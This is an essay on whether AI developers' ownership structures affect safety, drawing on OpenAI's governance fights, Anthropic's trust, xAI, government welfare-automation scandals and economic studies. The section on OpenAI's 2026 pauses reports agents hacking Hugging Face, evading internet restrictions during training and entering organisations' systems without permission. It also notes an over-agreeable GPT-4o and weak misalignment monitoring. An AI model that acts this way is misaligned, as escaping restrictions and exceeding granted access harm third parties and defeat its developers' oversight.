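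Ownership predicts these scores poorly. IBM, an ordinary listed company, scored high, while Anthropic and OpenAI finished in the middle. Large established firms averaged 46 and start-ups 36, but without IBM that difference almost disappears. Alibaba, a listed company, and DeepSeek, which a hedge fund owns, received the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. Both are Chinese, but two companies that disclose little will agree on many indicators anyway.

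On this limited evidence, a developer's customers predict its openness at least as well as its owners do. Neither index covers enough companies to separate the effects of customers and owners from each other, or from those of size, nationality and the founders' priorities. The histories of individual companies offer a different kind of evidence, because they include times when safety and money conflicted and an unusual company structure had a chance to affect the outcome.

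### OpenAI and its nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit because its founders wanted to develop AI without pressure to make a profit. It later needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that gave investors no vote and could pay them only up to a fixed limit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a legal duty to pursue its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone.

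In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. After five days Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

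This tested who controlled OpenAI more than how it treated safety. According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were concerned about the safety of OpenAI's products. But the episode exposed a weakness that would also matter in a dispute about safety. The board had full legal control, but most of the company's value lay in employees who could leave and computing power that Microsoft supplied. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept control of a company that had lost most of its value.

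In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and free it from the nonprofit's control, which its leaders said was necessary to attract investment. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. It completed the rest of the restructuring that October, which removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, and one of its committees oversees safety. Delaware's attorney general also got OpenAI to agree that the company's directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they make decisions about safety. On paper this is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who have to weigh the two.

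The Foundation now has a large financial interest in OpenAI. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. By the following May they were worth roughly $200 billion, a figure that Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* attributes to OpenAI's lawyers. The Foundation plans to spend $25 billion on health research and on protecting society against AI's risks. A delayed launch that lowered OpenAI's share price would reduce what the Foundation could give away. Its directors therefore have a stronger charitable reason to care about profit than the original board had.

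Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now runs a rival developer, asked a court to undo the change. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, and that he also wanted both men removed and the for-profit company ended. OpenAI's side replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit.

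After a three-week trial in May 2026, the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk said he would appeal. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, so the verdict is no evidence that the restructuring was proper or improper. The two attorneys general had already obtained more than Musk did, and the verdict suggests, as the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues, that private lawsuits are an unreliable way to hold a nonprofit to its purpose.

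### Anthropic and its trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust's power to choose directors grew in stages, up to a majority of the board. Trustees choose new trustees after consulting the company. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment. A large enough majority of shareholders can change it, and the required majority grows as the trust gains power.

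Anthropic's trust is further from daily business than OpenAI's original board was. Its members influence the company through the directors they choose, and do not run it or sit on its board. This makes a sudden confrontation like OpenAI's in 2023 less likely, but it also makes the trust's influence hard to observe. When Anthropic does something costly for safety, outsiders cannot tell whether the trust, the founders or commercial judgement was responsible.

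Anthropic made at least one such decision when it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models without restrictions. It was concerned about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and it lost the contract. A company interested only in revenue from that customer would have agreed, although the refusal may have helped Anthropic's reputation with other customers and its own staff. The Future of Life Institute also describes the limits of Anthropic's oversight. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

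In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

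To its credit, Anthropic let outside experts see unpublished and unflattering material for the review. The Future of Life Institute had found in June that almost no developer used this safeguard. But the review also showed that Anthropic, which had the best grade in the index, relied mostly on its models' limitations for safety, and those limitations are shrinking. A top ranking therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a developer's safeguards are adequate.

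### xAI's changes of form and owner

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. A month later it became a Nevada benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It quietly gave up that status in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025, in a lawsuit against OpenAI. xAI absorbed the social network X in 2025, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company in a deal that valued xAI at roughly $250 billion.

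Musk controlled xAI through all these changes, so its history is a useful test of how much legal form matters. The strength of a benefit corporation's duty to the public depends on who can enforce it. In general, members of the public cannot sue over it, and shareholders or directors have little chance of winning against someone who controls the company. When one person has that control, benefit corporation status is mainly a statement of that person's intentions. xAI dropped the status after 13 months with no apparent resistance.

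xAI's most serious scandal came just before SpaceX bought it. Around the start of 2026, people on X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. xAI first limited the image feature on X to paying subscribers, then said days later that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The company could have foreseen the harm, because software for undressing people in photographs had been notorious for years, and in 2025 xAI had itself released a "spicy" setting for making sexual images.

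The harm to the people in the photographs was the kind of externality that Bengio and colleagues described. Limiting the feature to subscribers reduced the number of people who could misuse it but preserved the subscription revenue. The index's reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports of the images, and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

Either Musk's control of xAI or its late start in a crowded market would explain its conduct better than its legal form does, and both factors were present throughout. The loss of benefit status should not be blamed for the scandal, because xAI had given up that status well over a year earlier and nothing suggests that anyone would have used it to stop the feature. SpaceX's purchase can't have caused the images either, since people made them before it happened.

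### Pledges to pause

Several developers have also published safety frameworks in which they promised to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous for their safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped such commitments.

Anthropic had promised to pause even if nobody else did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that promise with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's updated safety framework likewise allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protection. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind in effect cancelled its earlier commitment and Meta also retreated. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had weakened safety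 frameworks across the industry.

A serious argument for these changes is that, as in Polborn's model, a developer that is careful alone may make nobody safer, and if it stops developing AI, it also loses its influence. But every developer can use this argument at once. A promise that binds a company only when its rivals behave well gives no protection in a race, when protection is needed.

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation did not prevent the retreat, but this does not prove they were powerless, because their members may have agreed with it. The two founder-controlled advertising companies made the same choice. Four companies with three quite different ownership structures thus moved in the same direction within a short time, which suggests that competition was a common cause. However, the companies also read each other's policies and may have copied one another.

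By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Each set the condition that other leading companies, in China as well as the United States, stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. They resemble the firms in the middle case of Choi and colleagues' launch model, where each firm is willing to wait if it expects its rival to wait. In that case an agreement could help everyone, but nobody had defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

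### OpenAI's pauses and the 2026 break-ins

OpenAI then paused twice without waiting for its rivals. In August 2026 it disclosed a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the halt. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework.

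The company also introduced new rules for training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the rules require about 20 percent more computing during development, a cost OpenAI said it would not pass directly to customers. Companies rarely publish what a safeguard costs, and this cost is large for a company that spends billions on computing.

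Despite the new rules, there was another escape in September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company again stopped training and testing its most capable models and acknowledged that its safety case (the documented argument that the run was safe) had failed. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that later in October OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training.

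These pauses are better evidence of how OpenAI behaves than the wording of its framework, because they delayed its work while its rivals continued theirs. They also came after its models had caused trouble. A developer with no nonprofit above it might have done the same, because a model that breaks into other companies' computers can bring lawsuits, criminal investigations and the loss of business customers. The pauses are therefore consistent with the Foundation's mission influencing the decision, but also with a profit-seeking firm responding to harm when it expects to lose money.

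In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which their agents entered real organisations' systems without permission during tests. OpenAI answers to a nonprofit, a trust chooses directors at Anthropic, and founders hold decisive voting power at Google and Meta. None of these structures kept the companies from running agents that they could not reliably contain.

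The number of disclosed incidents is little evidence of which company was most careless, because it depends on how many agents each one ran, how closely it watched them and how much it chose to publish. OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the middle of October. A company with poor monitoring might never detect that many.

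## What happens when the owner is not seeking profit

Even OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, has to sell its models to pay for building the next ones. A government agency has no shareholders and earns no profit from the people it makes decisions about. Three of the best-documented failures of government-run automated systems happened in public welfare agencies. These failures suggest that profit is not the main cause of harm, since government systems should otherwise do noticeably better. Two of the systems followed simple fixed rules, and none resembled a modern language model, but all three made decisions about people who had little chance to object.

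### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2005 the Dutch tax office paid part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checked their claims afterwards. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" approach to mistakes. If a parent had left out a signature or paid too little of their own share of the costs, the office could reclaim the whole year's allowance. A hypothetical family that had received €15,000 and underpaid its share by €200 could owe the full €15,000. The poorest parents tended to owe the most because the scheme covered up to 96 percent of their costs, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

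The law did not require the tax office to cancel allowances outright. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised that the office could reduce them instead and should judge each case on its merits. The office chose the stricter reading, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Parliament had also passed the law without a general hardship clause. The cabinet had argued that the office needed to work like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way.

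The tax office chose whom to investigate in two ways. One was a self-learning model, introduced in 2013, which used several dozen indicators to give each application a risk score. Staff then checked the high-scoring applications by hand. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), found that these staff did not know why the model had selected a case. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, the model gave applicants higher scores if they were not Dutch, which the authority judged unlawful and discriminatory. The tax office dropped the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

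The other way was to investigate whole childcare centres. When a special team suspected a centre of organising fraud, the tax office could stop payments to all the parents who used it. Senior officials assumed, without evidence, that 80 percent of the parents in such cases were "bad" and 20 percent "good". The tax office told the data protection authority that the team did not use the risk model to choose its cases. By that account, officials applying a harsh rule caused much of the harm without using the model.

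Between 2012 and 2019 the tax office labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, which prevented them from repaying their debts at a rate they could afford. A later check of a random sample found that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified by 2020 standards, in some cases because nobody had properly recorded a reason. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though that figure does not show how many removals the debts caused.

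By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). They received about €40,400 on average, and more than €1.7 billion in total (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The number of recognised victims is not an exact count of the people the tax office wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the responsible minister called that account incorrect and incomplete, because the old postal records show only that the office sent a letter, not whether or how the parent replied. She also refused to reassess the cases, so the dispute may never be settled.

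Many officials knew something was wrong. In late 2014 they told the state secretary for finance that the rule could cause parents serious financial problems. He favoured a milder version but dropped it after officials at another ministry resisted. In March 2017 a technical adviser inside the tax office recommended compensating one group of parents, but managers refused. The National Ombudsman publicly criticised the office that August. The rule stayed in force until the end of 2019, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

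A savings target put some of the same pressure on the benefits department that profit puts on a company. From 2013 the department had €25 million a year for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the money by reducing incorrect payments. In late 2018 it moved staff from handling parents' objections to carrying out checks to meet the target. Its new director then had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. The limit that Meta reportedly placed on its team for vetting suspicious advertisers had a similar flaw. Both the target and the limit measured money gained or lost by the organisation and left out the harm to everyone else.

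Besides the target, officials faced demands to be tough on fraud after news broke in 2013 that a Bulgarian gang had been collecting Dutch benefits with false addresses. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed budget cuts, members of parliament, the courts and journalists as well as the tax office. It concluded that the financial targets had encouraged officials to look for more fraud "even where none existed".

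### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It replaced evidence about what people had earned with an average:

1. The department took a person's total pay from tax records, which often covered a whole year.
2. It spread this total evenly over the fortnights in that period.
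3. It compared the average with the income that the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits.
4. If the average was higher and the person could not prove it wrong, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the next six. Their income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The department would conclude that they earned A$1,000 a fortnight while reporting no income. The method works only for people with steady incomes, who are less likely to need benefits.

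Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the Australian government's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

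Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging had no proper legal basis. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly rejected the method. Each decision applied only to the person who had complained, and the government did not appeal, which kept the question away from higher courts. Official watchdogs did not stop the scheme either. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reports that the commission criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

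The government stopped using averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

In Robodebt, pressure to save money in the national budget played the role that profit plays in a company. The scheme's planners had promised savings of more than A$1 billion, and admitting that averaging was unlawful would have eliminated most of them. The public servants who defended the scheme gained nothing from the debts, but they worked for ministers who had announced the savings. Private companies helped collect the debts, but the department designed the method.

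### Michigan's MiDAS

In Michigan, private contractors built MiDAS, the state's unemployment insurance system, and the state operated it. Fast Enterprises was the main supplier, and the software company SAS supplied tools for detecting fraud. MiDAS compared what people had told the agency with what employers had reported. When the two differed, it sent the person a short questionnaire, often through an online account that they had stopped using. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS could find the person guilty of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

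MiDAS made these decisions without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. It flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in roughly that period. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93 percent of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people.

Human involvement helped, but not enough. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a review of about 28,000 further cases in which staff had taken some part. The agency reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the fall from 93 percent doesn't show exactly how much staff contributed. The result does show that human involvement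 is a weak safeguard if the person mostly accepts the software's answer.

The state auditor found in 2016 that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings had been upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Many people never appealed because the agency had not properly notified them of the accusation, and they learned of it after the deadline. The agency promised in autumn 2015 that employees would start checking the software's findings. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that auditors still wanted the agency to explain its accusations better the next April.

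Michigan had a more direct financial interest than the other two governments because it kept the penalties. The *Guardian* reported in December 2016 that the fund holding them had grown from about $3 million to $155 million in a few years. Each false accusation improved the agency's accounts until someone overturned it, though this does not prove that anyone tolerated false accusations to raise money.

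Michigan is weaker evidence about public ownership than the other two cases because contractors supplied the software. A supplier paid to deliver working software on schedule has little reason to check whether the accusations are true. However, the state decided to let MiDAS run without human review, and state law set the size of the penalties.

### Why correction took years

OpenAI began withdrawing its over-agreeable version of GPT-4o four days after releasing it. The three governments took much longer.

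| Scheme | An early warning | When the practice stopped | When victims got money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2009, from the government's lawyer | End of 2019 | Mostly from 2021; further claims still open in 2026 |
| Robodebt | 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | From 2020, with a second settlement in 2025 |
| MiDAS | 2015, from complaints and press reports | August 2015 for decisions without staff | Refunds by 2017; a $20 million settlement in 2022 |

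The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI, because millions of people could see its fault and it still had the old version ready to restore. OpenAI's customers could also leave, whereas a parent who dislikes how the tax office treats them cannot claim the allowance elsewhere. A welfare agency therefore has more power over the people it serves than almost any company does, and the agencies' slowness may have had as much to do with monopoly as with public ownership. This would fit the claim that monopoly makes harm worse, although economists who make that claim usually mean firms.

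Courts and appeals did not reliably make up for the missing competition. Dutch judges upheld the harshest reading of the law for years, the Australian government avoided a binding ruling, and people accused in Michigan often missed the deadline to appeal. Michigan's supreme court did not confirm until 2022, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that victims could sue the state for money over the violation of their rights.

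These cases show that removing the profit motive is not enough to prevent serious harm. They do not show that public systems are worse than private ones, or even equally bad, because these cases are famous for having gone wrong. Nobody has counted the government systems that work acceptably, and welfare agencies do different work from AI companies. A fair comparison needs public and private owners doing the same job for the same kind of people.

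### A theory of when ownership matters

*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, sets out the standard economic theory of this comparison. Its main example is prisons, which a government can run itself or pay a company a fixed price to run. A contract can specify cell size and the number of guards, but specifying how well guards should handle a violent prisoner is much harder.

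In the model, the person managing the prison can put effort into two kinds of new idea. Effort e goes into cutting costs. It saves c(e), but it also lowers quality by b(e), in ways that the contract does not rule out. Effort i goes into improving quality, which is worth β(i) to society. All these quantities are in money, and each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The best choice for society is to keep going until one more unit of effort brings a net gain of exactly one:

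c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to bargain with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The private owner therefore chooses

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

The first condition no longer contains b′ because the owner ignores the loss of quality. The result is too much cost-cutting and too little improvement.

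A public manager needs the government's approval for either kind of idea, and the government takes the loss of quality into account. But it can also carry out part of the idea without the manager, who has less to bargain with. If λ is the part of the gain that depends on the manager's cooperation, the manager chooses

(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1.

The public manager does not damage quality to save money, but has little reason to do anything else either. In the next table, λ is one half, so a public manager receives a quarter of any net gain. (The figures are invented.)

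| Idea | Net gain to society before effort | Effort it takes | Private owner | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire cheaper, less experienced staff: saves 10, lowers quality by 15 | −5 | 2 | Does it, and keeps 10 | Does not do it |
| Find a cheaper supplier of the same food: saves 6 | 6 | 2 | Does it, and keeps 6 | Does not bother, because the reward is 1.5 |
| Improve training: raises quality by 10 | 10 | 3 | Does it, and receives 5 | Does not bother, because the reward is 2.5 |

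The private owner does better on two of the three ideas. If the contract could require experienced staff, the private owner would do at least as well on all three, and there would be no case for public ownership. Hart and colleagues conclude that public ownership is best when cost-cutting can do serious damage that a contract cannot prevent and when new ideas matter little. They think this describes maximum-security prisons. They favour private owners when innovation is valuable or when customers can punish poor quality by going elsewhere. They also warn that real governments do not always pursue the public interest, and that corruption and political patronage can change which type of owner is better.

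### Ambulances in Stockholm

Daniel Knutsson and Björn Tyrefors tested this kind of prediction in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (2022). The study covers 2009 to 2016, when the Stockholm region paid both private companies and a public one to run ambulances. Dispatchers sent whichever ambulance could reach the patient soonest, and the ambulances were constantly moving, so patients who called from the same area at a similar time got a public or private ambulance almost by chance.

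The private companies cost less and did better on what their contracts measured, such as how fast they reached the patient. But their patients were 1.4 percent more likely to die within three years, an outcome the contracts did not measure. If 200 of every 1,000 patients would have died anyway, that is about three more deaths per 1,000. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate about 420 extra deaths a year. Their evidence suggests that the private companies saved money on the quality of ambulance staff.

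This is the strongest of the three studies from other industries because patients could not choose their ambulance and both kinds of owner worked for the same buyer. Its results also match the theory closely, since the private companies did better on what the contract specified and worse on what it didn't. The health-score software that Obermeyer and colleagues audited did well on the one measure its industry checked but had a similar weakness elsewhere.

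The size of the effect does not carry over to AI. Ambulance care depends on the crew's skill on each call, which few outsiders see. A given version of a software product works the same way for every customer, so a buyer can test it thousands of times before paying. That should make it easier to specify quality in a contract for software than for an ambulance service, at least for faults the buyer thinks to test for.

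### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), by Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues, studies their purchases of American nursing homes. Comparing death rates directly would be misleading because the nursing homes owned by private equity attracted healthier patients. The researchers therefore used the distance from where each patient lived to the nearest nursing home owned by private equity and to the nearest one that was not. People tend to choose a nursing home nearby, and living slightly closer to one owned by private equity should not in itself affect anyone's health.

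For patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance, going to one owned by private equity raised short-term mortality by 11 percent. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards fell. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers also found that patients were 50 percent more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs, which are risky for old people but can make them easier to manage.

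This study compares nursing home owners under strong pressure to raise profits quickly with owners under less pressure. It does not compare for-profit homes with nonprofit ones, because most American nursing homes are run for profit. The result supports the claim that the strength of the profit motive matters even among businesses that all have to make money, and it fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction about managers' profit shares.

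It is less clear which AI companies resemble these nursing homes. Investors in frontier developers have mostly paid for growth and tolerated large losses, so those developers are under pressure to launch quickly and have less reason to save on staff. A mature software company that a new owner has loaded with debt would be a closer match, as would a supplier of hiring software whose new owner dismissed the people who tested the software for bias.

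### Public and private polluters

Local governments own many American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, and private organisations own others. All of them must obey the Clean Air Act or the Safe Drinking Water Act. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro used records from 2000 to 2011 to compare how often each kind of owner broke these laws and what happened after violations.

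| | Public owners compared with private owners |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| Serious violations of that act | 20% more likely |
| Fines for those that broke it | 20% less likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more |
| Failures by water utilities to monitor their water properly | 29% more likely |

Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to politics. A company that breaks the law can expect a fine that reduces its profit. When a town's water utility breaks the law, the town's residents pay the fine, though they are the people the law protects. Town officials can also lobby against the regulator, and repairs require higher water bills, which voters dislike. Regulators therefore have less power over public owners, and they seem to use that power less fully.

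The study is weaker evidence of cause than the other two because public ownership of plants was not assigned by anything close to random chance. Public water systems may be older or serve poorer towns, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this. Still, the finding contradicts the common assumption that public owners need less oversight. It is also relevant to AI because governments increasingly use AI in policing, welfare and border control, where a regulator would have to act against another part of the state.

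The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the unlawful use of nationality, according to its decision. It fined the tax office's parent ministry another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters and blamed years of negligence, according to an account in Officiële Bekendmakingen. Taxpayers, not shareholders, paid both fines. In August 2025, more than five years after its first report, the authority was still urging the tax office to plan how it would test its automated selection tools, according to its *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025). The tax office delivered a plan by the December deadline.

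### Checking the cases against the theory

Hart and colleagues' basic model assumes that a government counts all the harm its services do. Allowing for governments that do not, and for rules with penalties, gives a simple condition. An owner will drop a safeguard if

s > wh + F,

where s is the money saved, h is the harm to other people, w is the weight the owner gives that harm compared with money, and F is the penalty the owner expects. Suppose the saving is 10 and the harm is 15.

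| Owner and rule | w | F | wh + F | Drops the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private owner, no rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Public owner that counts all the harm, no rule | 1 | 0 | 15 | No |
| Public owner under pressure to save, no rule | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Private owner, enforced rule | 0 | 12 | 12 | No |
| Public owner under pressure to save, weakly enforced rule | 0.2 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

Ownership matters in the first two rows because no rule covers the harm and one owner cares about it. Ownership doesn't matter when the public owner cares too little about the harm, or when both owners expect a penalty larger than the saving. In the last two rows, a private owner can behave better than a public one under the same law.

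The ambulance study fits the first two rows and the pollution study fits the last two. The welfare scandals are closest to the last row. Discrimination by nationality was already illegal in the Netherlands, and Australian law did not permit averaging, so both countries had rules that covered much of the harm, but nobody enforced them against the state in time. Savings targets and the political demand for toughness also led officials to give less weight to the people they accused.

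The nursing-home result fits less well, because American nursing homes are heavily regulated, with inspections and minimum standards, yet a change of owner still affected how many patients died. Either the penalties were too small or the standards missed some of what keeps patients alive. A rule makes ownership irrelevant only for the harms it covers, and it is difficult to cover them all in any service where quality is hard to describe.

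For AI, this suggests that ownership should matter least for products with a narrow task and a known fault. A police force that buys face recognition can demand a maximum rate of false matches for each group of people, and a private supplier then has as much reason as a public one to meet it. Ownership should matter more for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might harm someone. Even then, a nonprofit or public owner would help only if it gave real weight to preventing those harms when doing so conflicted with its budget, and if competition did not force it to relax its standards, as can happen in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

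## What changed after rules were imposed

If an enforced penalty can outweigh an owner's motives, a company should behave differently once a rule applies to it, even under the same owner. Few studies of AI rules test this directly. Most count documents, such as policies and audit summaries, because companies publish these far more readily than data on harm, but a company can publish everything the law requires and still sell a biased product.

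### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and studying their risks to society. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

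Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared the commitments with what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

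OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple came last with 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Corporate form explains little of this spread. Inflection, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, scored 37 percent, the same as the data company Palantir. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, but they were also among the richest companies on the list.

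Companies did best on promises that also served their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which is useful advertising. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so some of these companies may have had good security that they didn't disclose.

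Some scores are also generous because the promises were vague. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

These scores don't measure what the commitments changed, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed or compare them with companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments, in which case the commitments mostly described what companies were already doing.

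### New York City's bias audits

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial software. Employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test each tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use it. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day.

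The auditor divides each group's success rate by the rate of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women reach the next stage, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The audits cover only race and sex, so they would not have revealed the fault in the hiring software that wrongly rejected applicants over fifty.

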